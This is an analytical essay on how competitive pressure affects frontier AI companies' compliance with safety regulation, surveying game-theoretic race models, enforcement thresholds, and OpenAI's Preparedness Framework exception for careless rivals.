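# Competitive pressure and compliance with AI regulation among frontier AI companies

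## Why a company in a race might break a rule

A frontier company is one with the computing power and researchers to train the most capable AI models of its time. At the end of 2026 the term covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and most people would add Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Governments have started to write rules for these companies on testing, disclosure and security, and nearly all of them take time to follow. As in any industry, whether a company obeys depends partly on the penalty for disobeying. It also depends on what the company thinks its rivals will do while it complies, and in AI this can matter much more than the penalty.

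In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over three anonymous rounds in late 2025. "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest average severity. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) if companies and governments carried on as they were, though an average of opinions is not precise to a decimal place. When they assumed some pragmatic mitigations, the estimate was no longer above 10 percent, which suggests that they thought the risk could be reduced.

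### The companies and the rules they face

There are few frontier AI developers largely because the work takes so much computing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, covers just five top frontier developers. Epoch AI used the electric power that OpenAI reported for its data centers to calculate that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million AI chips. Global spending on AI infrastructure was then approaching $1 trillion a year, and a newcomer could not easily afford to compete. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so they depend on the companies that do. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's count, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

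Researchers are the other scarce input. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, points out that a company that gets scarce hardware, data or talent early gains an advantage over later ones. Scarcity therefore limits the number of competitors, which ought to make agreement among them easier, but it also gives each of them a reason to hurry.

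The rules that apply to these companies differ greatly in how binding they are. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law enforces. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed one with President Trump in September 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules.

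Transparency laws such as California's SB 53 require companies to publish their safety policies and follow them. The EU AI Act imposes binding duties backed by fines. A government can also order a company to withdraw a model, as the United States did to Anthropic in June 2026. Authorities can easily check whether a company has obeyed a withdrawal order, because anyone can see whether the model is on sale, but they may have no way of knowing whether a company has kept a promise about internal testing.

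### A company with no rival

Take first a company that has no competitor to worry about. Obeying a rule has a compliance cost, c, in money, staff, computing power and delay. Disobeying carries an expected penalty: the probability p that the authorities catch and sanction the company, multiplied by everything the sanction would cost it. That total consists of a fine, F, and other losses, L, such as lawsuits and departing customers. The company complies when

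c < p(F + L).

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies this inequality to India's data protection law. In its illustration, complying costs 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion and the damage to reputation is another 1 billion. With a 15 percent chance of a breach that leads to a sanction, the expected penalty is 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying. Complying is cheaper whenever that chance is above about 3 percent. The analysis concludes that the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine.

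Detection takes time, though. In a second illustration from the same book, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and notices a fault in an inspected control four times out of five. The auditor has a 32 percent chance of finding any given fault in one audit and a 69 percent chance over three annual audits, but several generations of AI models come out in three years.

There is reason to think that p is low for AI and that L is smaller than it should be. Askell and colleagues argue that regulators, customers and developers all have trouble measuring how safe a model is. Much of the harm from an unsafe model would also fall on people who never bought it, and the company loses nothing unless a court, a regulator or the public makes it pay. Nor can a company pay more than it has, so the worst accidents count for less in its decisions than they do for society.

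In a made-up example, complying with a rule costs a company $10 million. If the company violates the rule, it has a 10 percent chance of a sanction, which would bring a $1 million fine and $49 million in other losses, so the expected penalty is $5 million. By the inequality, the company violates the rule, because complying costs more than the expected penalty. But a violation might also cost the company $15 million whether or not anyone catches it, because an unsafe model puts customers off AI products. The expected cost of violating would then be $20 million, and a company with no rival would comply.

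### Adding a rival

A company with rivals can gain a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain from reaching a capability or a market before they do. Askell and colleagues list its usual sources. The first company can patent its discoveries or keep them secret, its customers find it hard to switch, and it can buy up scarce inputs.

Companies that come second can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the regulations are clear. Some of the business literature the paper cites finds that these benefits often outweigh the advantage of being first. If that held for AI, the pressure to cut corners would be weaker. The paper's analysis covers the more pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

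Suppose two companies, A and B, are equal. If one violates the rule while the other complies, the violator gains a lead worth 100 and the other loses 100. If both do the same thing, neither leads. Each violation harms both companies by 15, since customers and legislators may not distinguish a careless AI company from a careful one. The other numbers stay as they were.

| | B complies | B violates |
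|---|---|---|
| A complies | A −10, B −10 | A −125, B +80 |
| A violates | A +80, B −125 | A −35, B −35 |

If both companies comply, each pays the compliance cost of 10. If both violate, each loses 35, made up of the expected penalty of 5 and 15 of harm from each of the two violations. A company that violates alone gains 100 but loses 5 to the expected penalty and 15 to the harm from its own violation, which leaves it with 80. A company that complies alone loses 125, because it pays 10 to comply, loses 100 to its rival and suffers 15 of harm from the rival's violation.

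If B complies, A gets 80 by violating and −10 by complying. If B violates, A gets −35 by violating and −125 by complying. Violating is better by 90 in both cases, which makes it what game theorists call a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both violate and each gets −35, although each would have gotten −10 if both had complied.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if none defected. Under the standard test in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), defecting alone has the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. Here those payoffs are +80, −10, −35 and −125, respectively.

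Each company will comply regardless of what the other does only if the expected penalty, p(F + L), exceeds its net gain from violating. That gain is 95, which is 100 from taking the lead or avoiding falling behind, plus 10 in saved compliance costs, minus 15 in harm to itself. F + L is only 50, so even catching every violation would not be enough. If detection stayed at 10 percent, F + L would have to exceed 950, which means raising the fine from 1 to more than 901. The advice to spend on detection before fines was sound for a company on its own, where the stakes were already far above the cost of complying. It fails here because the gain from violating is larger than the whole sanction.

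Polyak and Zdyrski (2026), in *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?*, find a similar condition for drug companies. In their two-company game, a company that complies pays a compliance cost and loses a further amount if its rival reaches the market first. If both companies cut corners, each pays a fine. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the fine is larger than the compliance cost but smaller than that cost plus the loss from being second. A fine in this range leaves both companies worse off than if both had complied, but is too small to make either of them comply.

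Askell and colleagues ask why companies do not race to the bottom on safety in every industry where speed is profitable, using pharmaceuticals as their example. They answer that regulation, liability and customers have together made unsafe products expensive for established industries. That is plausible, but drug makers' compliance record is far from clean. Polyak and Zdyrski cite a count of 482 settlements between drug makers and US federal and state authorities from 1991 to 2021, worth $62.3 billion.

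The dilemma in the example depends on the harm that violators do to each company. Without it, two violators would lose 5 each and two compliers 10 each, so the companies would be better off if both broke the rule, a situation game theorists call a deadlock. The public might still need the rule, but no company would have a selfish reason to want it. With these numbers, mutual compliance is better for the companies only if each violator does more than 2.5 of harm to each company.

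In the race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe developers earn 2 each in a single round, and two safe ones earn 1 each. This is a deadlock, because both developers do better when both are unsafe than when both are safe. Over the whole race, two safe developers can expect 59 each, while two unsafe ones can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance that their accumulated risks do not ruin them. Once the risk of ruin passes about 13 percent, two safe developers can expect more than two unsafe ones, and the deadlock becomes a dilemma.

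Dasdan (2026) argues informally in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that real AI companies plausibly face these payoffs, but does not claim to have established this. A company that accelerates may capture the market if its rivals hold back, and one that holds back may become obsolete if its rivals accelerate.

Dasdan discusses the serious objection that a company confident of winning may prefer the race. Suppose that when both companies violate the rule, one still ends up with the lead and gains 100, while the other loses 100. A company that puts its chance of winning above 62.5 percent then expects to gain more if both violate the rule than if both comply. Dasdan replies that a disaster would hurt the winner too, that nobody knows in advance who will win, and that leads in AI may not last. The first reply would persuade only a company that believes the disaster could happen, and Dasdan concedes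 that companies may not take such risks into account. If two companies were each 70 percent sure of winning, neither would want the rule, even though they could not both be right.

The example also assumes that companies care only about money. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption as a worst case. They do not find it plausible, because the people who run and staff these companies have consciences, and they warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help make them so. Their model also simplifies in other ways that matter for regulation. In reality, compliance comes in degrees, a company can underinvest in safety without meaning to, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it has kept its word.

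### When confidence in the rival decides

In a variant of this example, the lead is worth only 5 to the leader and the other numbers stay the same, so the follower still loses 100 by falling behind. This could happen if competitors copy new capabilities quickly, or if a regulator takes away most of what a violator gained.

Violating alone now brings 5 − 5 − 15 = −15 instead of +80, and the other payoffs are unchanged. A now does better by complying if B complies (−10 against −15) but still does better by violating if B violates (−35 against −125), so neither choice is dominant any more. Both complying and both violating are stable outcomes, because neither company gains by changing its choice alone.

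This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate as long as it is confident that the others will. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) calls this a "trust dilemma" and argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is one, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because the race is so dangerous that each state would rather cooperate if the other did. Whether the argument applies to companies depends on how much a lead is actually worth to them and how much they think it is worth.

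Askell and colleagues' method for deciding whether A should comply is to weight each outcome by the probability that the rival cooperates, then compare the two choices. If q is the probability that B complies, A can expect −10q − 125(1 − q) from complying and −15q − 35(1 − q) from violating. Complying is better when q is above roughly 0.947, so A must be about 95 percent sure that B will comply, even though both companies would rather comply together. The threshold is high because complying leaves A 90 worse off than violating if B violates, and only 5 better off if B complies.

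Stronger enforcement helps here. If the chance of a sanction rises from 10 to 40 percent, the expected penalty rises from 5 to 20, and the confidence A needs falls from 95 to 79 percent. If the regulator caught every violation, A would need only 47 percent confidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same improvements would not have changed anyone's decision.

Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a quantity in the example:

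- more trust that the rival will comply (a higher q);
- a better result when both comply;
- a smaller loss from complying alone;
- a smaller gain from violating alone;
- a worse result when both violate.

A company that can show it is complying also gives its rival a reason to comply, while a visible lapse gives the rival a reason not to. Outside inspection therefore helps both by catching violators and by letting a company that would like to comply check whether its rival is complying. Close competition makes trust harder, because when two companies are nearly level, a small shortcut can decide which of them leads, and each has more reason to suspect the other of taking it.

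Companies also face this choice repeatedly, which can make the original prisoner's dilemma behave more like an assurance game. Suppose the two companies play it again with every new generation of models, and each complies until it notices a violation, then violates forever after. Dasdan proves an exact condition for this arrangement to hold, which compares a company's one-time gain from violating, 90 here, with the 25 it loses in every later round once cooperation has collapsed.

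If the rival notices every violation, cooperation holds as long as a company values each round at least 78 percent as much as the one before. If the rival notices only one violation in ten, the threshold is 97 percent. Companies that expect the race to end soon will not value future rounds that highly. Askell and colleagues argue that very rapid progress in AI would make the situation more like a game played only once and reduce the incentive to cooperate.

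### What else a company can do

A company can also reinterpret the rule. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) study "avoision", conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They classify the ways a company might do this under the EU AI Act. It can arrange its product so that the law does not apply, claim an exemption (such as those for scientific research or open-source models), or fit the product into a category with lighter duties. In one hypothetical case, a company places a person between an AI system and the final decision, then argues that the system is not autonomous enough to count, even though people tend to follow the system's advice.

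Their examples of companies doing such things come mostly from other fields. In 2001, for instance, Chrysler designed a car to qualify as a light truck under US environmental rules. They found little documented avoision of the AI Act, which was still new.

Their account of the motive fits the two-company example well. A company facing high compliance costs wants to get around the law, but heavy fines push it to stay formally within it. If A's lawyers can find a convenient reading of the rule at a cost of 2, and the reading holds up, A gets 100 − 2 − 15 = 83 when B complies, slightly more than it would get by violating openly. A higher fine wouldn't change this payoff and would only make open violation less attractive by comparison, so drafting matters more here than enforcement.

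A company may also keep a model out of a country whose rules it finds too expensive, or delay the release until it can meet them. This gives up sales, so it makes most sense where the market is small compared with the cost of complying. Staying out of a market may not be enough to avoid its rules, however. Yew and colleagues note that the EU AI Act can apply when people in the EU use a system's output, even if the company never sold the system there. A company that withholds a model from customers can also keep using it for its own research, so rivals may still see it pulling ahead even if it appears restrained to the public.

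Finally, a company can lobby before a rule exists, or afterwards to change it. The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma give it reasons to lobby both for and against regulation. With no rule, both companies would cut corners and each would lose 30 from the resulting harm. Under a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competing company at once, each would lose 10 if the rule were strong enough for both to obey. Each company should therefore prefer an enforced common rule to none. It would like an exemption for itself even better, since it would then have the lead without the penalty. Companies do sometimes ask for regulation. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft's call in 2018 for a law requiring every company that sells facial recognition to invest in reducing the technology's risks.

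## What formal models of an AI race predict

The two-company example gave each company only two choices and assumed the payoffs. Economists and game theorists have built fuller models in which companies choose how careful to be or how fast to move. Hardly any of the numbers in these models come from observing real companies. The models are mainly useful for working out which features of a race would make it dangerous and which rules would help.

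### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's utility is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures enmity between the teams, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

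Take the case where nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. The cost is an extra probability ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

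s = μ/(en).

In the model, teams take more care over safety when differences in capability decide the race, because skimping on safety then gains them little. They take less care when more teams compete, because each team will probably lose and so risks little by making its own AI more dangerous.

Knowing more makes things worse. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

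| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Each team knows everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks with safety. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team's lead over the second limits how much safety it can maintain, and a narrow lead allows very little.

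There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At μ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent. When enmity and μ are both low, full public information can be safer than private information.

The result about information depends on the assumption that each team chooses its level of safety only once. Teams learn how close their rivals are but cannot respond if a rival skimps on safety, so the information can only give them a reason to do the same.

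### When a safety rule would do harm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) finds that a race creates a dilemma only under some conditions. In the model, developers compete over W rounds for a final prize B and earn smaller benefits along the way. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one and saves the cost of precautions, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything. Developers tend to copy those who do better.

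If the finish is near, the prize outweighs everything else. Two safe developers share it, which is worth B/2W to each per round. Two unsafe developers also share it, but they finish s times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p, so each gets (1 − p)sB/2W. Both are better off safe when

p > 1 − 1/s.

An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth (1 − p)sB/W, and leaves its rival almost nothing. Safe behavior tends to spread only if it pays better against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires

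p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the two thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers become safe without a regulator. Below 33 percent, they are unsafe, and a rule that forced them to be safe would make them worse off. Between the thresholds, unsafe behavior spreads even though everyone would gain from safety. From about 67 to 78 percent, the payoffs form an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer whose rival is safe does better by staying safe too.

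In a long race, the earnings from each round matter more than the distant prize, and unsafe developers put those earnings at risk. Safe behavior can then spread even where the risk is low enough that developers would gain from moving faster. Based on the model, Han and colleagues suggest that regulators encourage risk-taking in that case. With more than two developers, the dilemma covers a wider range of risks. In a short race, it extends to the highest risks, so no level of risk makes developers act safely on their own.

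The warning against regulating everywhere is weaker than it looks, because the model measures welfare as the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues also let the competitors share the damage from a setback, which left the thresholds unchanged in short races, but the model still leaves out harm to people outside the race. Counting that harm would narrow the range of risks over which a safety rule does harm. A regulator would also have to know both the risk and the length of the race, and neither is easy to measure in AI.

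*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides some evidence on whether people behave as the model assumes. In the experiment, 338 people played a related race in pairs. Unsafe moves were again 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and the maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent. By the thresholds above, these levels fall below, inside and above the dilemma, although the payoffs were not identical to the model's. The researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. People's general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

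Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had done so in the previous round. Players who were behind also chose it more often than players who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so they need to be tested again. If the patterns hold up, a company may cut corners because a rival has done so, even where the risk ought to deter it.

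### The price of a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much faster competing frontier companies develop AI than they would under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research for the whole period. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

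Each month during this period carries some chance of a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI. This monthly hazard rises with model capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge grows. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research reduces the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. Slowing down gives safety research more time, but it also means living longer with models that are already dangerous. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

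A company that arrives at the end of the period after T months has the payoff

U = e^(−H̄) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B).

The first factor is the probability that no catastrophe happens, where H̄ is the average of H over all the companies. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them. The second factor discounts later gains at a monthly rate r. In the bracket, B is what the company is worth whether or not it leads the market, Π is a commercial prize for the leader, and p is the company's chance of winning it.

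The first company to arrive does not automatically win. Its chance is

p = e^(−κT) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all companies),

so each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ. If κ is zero, the prize is a lottery, and if κ is very large, the first to arrive takes everything. Gan uses κ = 0.075. A company that arrives a year before two equal rivals then wins with a probability of 55 percent instead of 33.

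Now suppose that one of N equal companies considers arriving a month later. Gan defines V, the value of a month, as the amount by which one more month of delay would lower cumulative hazard. The company's own research produces one Nth of the industry's hazard, so by waiting alone it lowers the total by V/N. The delay costs it r because its gains come later. It also costs κ(N − 1)π/N in lost chances of winning, where π is the prize as a share of everything the industry stands to gain, Π/(Π + NB). Multiplying both sides by N, the company accepts the delay only if

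V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A common rule delays every company by the same month. The hazard falls by the full V and nobody loses ground to a rival, so the delay is worthwhile for the industry whenever

V ≥ r.

Gan assumes three companies (N = 3), a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month (r) and a prize that makes up half of the industry's value (π = 0.5). For a racing company, Nr is 0.75 percent and κ(N − 1)π is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent. The company therefore accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard by at least the sum of the two, about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough.

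Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize. Another 0.5 points come from what Gan calls the hazard externality, meaning that each company bears only part of the hazard its speed adds. A company that slows down also protects its rivals' businesses, but it gains nothing from doing so.

### What a common rule achieves

These hurdles lead to very different speeds:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
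|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing for a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule here is the one that would be best for the companies themselves, and it almost stops capability research. Takeoff still ends in under six years because computing power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, it would reduce risk only about 40 percent as much, so most of the benefit depends on a delay of several years.

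Putting Gan's numbers into the payoff formula shows why the companies would not slow down on their own. Suppose each can choose only the racing speed or the speed under the common rule. In units of B, each company gets about 1.6 if all three go slowly and 0.5 if all three race. A company that races while the other two go slowly gets 2.2, and one that goes slowly while the other two race gets 0.3. These payoffs rank in the same order as in the two-company prisoner's dilemma, even though racing now carries a 75 percent chance of losing everything.

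One company's restraint helps, but not much. If it cuts its research to the 0.06 percent that the common rule would require, its two rivals slow down from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Even if the rivals had kept to their old speed, the probability would have fallen to about 61 percent, because one of three sources of danger would have nearly disappeared.

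Rivals may speed up when one company holds back. In Gan's model, they respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), and by speeding up if it is smaller. The two are equal in the baseline, so rivals respond only to a large change. If the prize were somewhat smaller, a small slowdown would lead them to speed up.

Requiring racing companies to spend more on safety makes them less willing to wait, because a delay removes less danger when models are already safer. In Gan's model, raising every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power increases capability research from 50 to 75 percent, the most then possible. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 54 percent, but adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent.

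Gan also models a 25 percent increase in the knowledge gained from each month of safety research. If companies kept the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because they speed up in response, it falls only to 66 percent. In the cases Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain from better safety research. Most of the gain remains, so the result is not a reason to spend less on safety.

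In the model, the race disappears if every company publishes its capability findings immediately. All of them then work from the same knowledge, so no company can get ahead. Each company's research also moves the whole industry forward, so the company bears the full hazard that its work adds, and the hurdle falls to r, as under a common rule. Gan acknowledges that real open-source releases do not meet this condition. Companies publish with a delay and keep some research private, and both practices restore part of the incentive to race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read what the companies publish.

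Gan applies this analysis to the White House Accord that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each company's hurdle stays at 8.3 percent a month and the race continues as before. The promised audits could still reduce risk by making companies put more effort into safety, though faster racing would offset part of the reduction. Turning the accord's promises into law would make them binding but still leave each company free to choose its speed. The model cannot be used to predict how well the accord's monitoring would work, and an audit that caught a dangerous model in time might be very valuable.

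### How far to trust these numbers

The model assumes the 18 months and the 75 percent rather than predicting them. Both figures, and the number of companies, come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group described itself as "highly uncertain" and offered the figures "for the sake of example." Gan also treats them as a scenario.

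Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, and chose the value of κ that makes them do so. With this spending, V is 8.3 percent a month, and without a contest the hurdle would be only 0.75. Because κ was chosen to match the assumed spending, the contest has to account for the rest of the hurdle, so its large share is not evidence about how companies actually compete.

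The 6 percent under a common rule depends heavily on Gan's assumption that safety research adds knowledge at a constant rate for as long as the takeoff lasts. By the end of 69 months, this knowledge would cut the hazard to about 0.3 percent of what it would otherwise be, compared with about 21 percent at the end of an 18-month race. That is a lot to expect of research done mostly on weaker models. The AI Futures Project argues that time is more valuable late in a takeoff, when more capable AI can help with the safety work. If research added no knowledge, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow companies down in Gan's model.

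Gan tests a less dangerous scenario in which full-speed development has a 25 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A common rule lowers that chance to 3.8 percent. The hurdle for a racing company is 1.7 percent a month, still about seven times the hurdle under the rule, though the explanation for the difference changes.

In the baseline, racing adds 69 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. The share of this increase due to the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. If the contest is removed first, by making the prize independent of speed, the probability falls by 63 points, or 91 percent of the increase. If the externality is removed first, by making companies count all the hazard from their own research, the probability falls to 33 percent, and the contest explains only 39 percent of the increase. The average of the two shares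 is 65 percent. In the less dangerous scenario, the shares are 69 and 20 percent, with an average of 44, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. A policy that made leads less valuable would then reduce the risk less than the baseline suggests.

Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with even lower median probabilities, between 5 and 10 percent, though the surveys do not assume a full-speed takeoff. When the probability is below about 12 percent, no value of κ produces the assumed race, because discounting and the hazard externality alone push companies past the 50 percent share.

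If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, the calibration fails because no value of κ makes 50 percent a stable choice. The same total danger falls into fewer months, so each month spent with a dangerous model carries more risk and a delay is worth less. Companies still have an incentive to race. If κ stays at 0.075, companies facing a 9-month takeoff race as fast as they can and finish in 7 months, with a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

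### Whether more companies make a race riskier

In Gan's model, adding companies raises both the hurdle and the share of computing power used for research. With two companies, the hurdle is 5 percent a month and research takes up 11 percent of computing power. With three, the figures are 8.3 and 50 percent, and with four, 10.6 and 95 percent. These results assume that each new company brings its own computing power and that the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same. If every company instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, each may do less research as others enter, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

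*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry in which companies divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more companies share the pool, more of it goes to speed, and AI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of disaster. Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

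The two models differ on how rivals respond when one company slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors find that if a company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partway, and only if the company's restraint is large. The difference may arise because companies in Gan's model choose only their speed and cannot move resources into safety when the pressure eases.

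Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors also find that limiting companies' resources can make AI less safe. More resources per company always bring AI sooner, but below the critical market size they also make it safer, because companies spend some of the extra on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Limiting competitors would be hard to defend in most industries, where regulators want more of them. Gan's model can't be used to judge whether the policy would be better overall, because it leaves out prices and the benefits to customers.

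### Whether companies can watch each other

In Gan's model, companies choose their speed once and cannot react to each other, so a voluntary agreement to slow down is bound to fail. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time, between a full stop (0) and full speed (1). The highest safe level of capability rises at a constant speed g. If either company exceeds it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises.

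When both companies race, their profits grow at rate α − β. When both keep pace with safety, which advances at rate g, profits grow at g(α − β), so pacing lowers growth by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard from racing, suitably averaged over the race, is below this loss, the companies cannot sustain pacing. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer stable, because a company in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between these two values, pacing and racing are both stable, as in an assurance game. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this middle range runs from a hazard of 0.5 to 1 per unit of time. With g = 0.9, it runs from 0.1 to 0.2, so faster safety research makes pacing possible at much lower hazards.

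In the middle range, the fear of setting off a race can sustain pacing, just as it can sustain compliance in the repeated two-company game. Hidden progress undermines this, because a company that works on internal models for a time L before its rival sees the results can gain a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival responds. With the same discount rate of 3 and constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can survive a lag of up to about 0.6 units of time. The limit falls to only about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6, because companies that have less to fear from a disaster need to see their rivals' progress sooner for pacing to hold.

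Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a role for embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to a company's models and staff. These evaluators would shorten the lag by reporting on internal progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to what they learn about each other, and each knows that the other would respond to a shortcut. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model could not respond to what they learned. Players in the race experiment tended to answer an unsafe move with one of their own. This makes the threat of retaliation a believable deterrent, but it also means that a single lapse or false alarm could start a race.

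If capabilities are already far beyond what is safe, the leading company in this model prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while the danger remained. Pacing also fails when the hazard is below the lower limit, however well the companies can observe each other.

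## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can keep to a slow pace because each knows the other would respond to a shortcut by speeding up. Some frontier companies have written a similar condition into their safety frameworks, which are published policies setting out the risks a company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a risk threshold. These frameworks began as voluntary commitments, so a company that broke one risked only the reactions of staff, customers and the public. California's SB 53 has since made the frameworks binding, but each company still chooses most of what it promises.

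A company that promised to comply whatever its rivals did could end up being the only one that complies, as in the two-company example. Making the promise conditional on rivals' compliance gives them a reason to comply too, but only if the company can see what they are doing and respond quickly.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates a model High if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and Critical if it could create a qualitatively new kind of threat. The company says it will have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it promises them during development as well.

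The exception applies when another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, but only if it

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
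- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI reasons that a careless rival raises the risk for everyone, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Its announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only a rival that releases such a model, but the framework also covers one that develops it. Outsiders can test a released model, but OpenAI would have trouble confirming anything about the safeguards on a rival's unreleased model.

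Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the exception when OpenAI published it. The third condition partly addresses their objection by requiring OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than the careless rival. Companies with the same clause would therefore not keep undercutting one another indefinitely, but they could all still lower their safeguards to just above the level of the least careful company in the industry.

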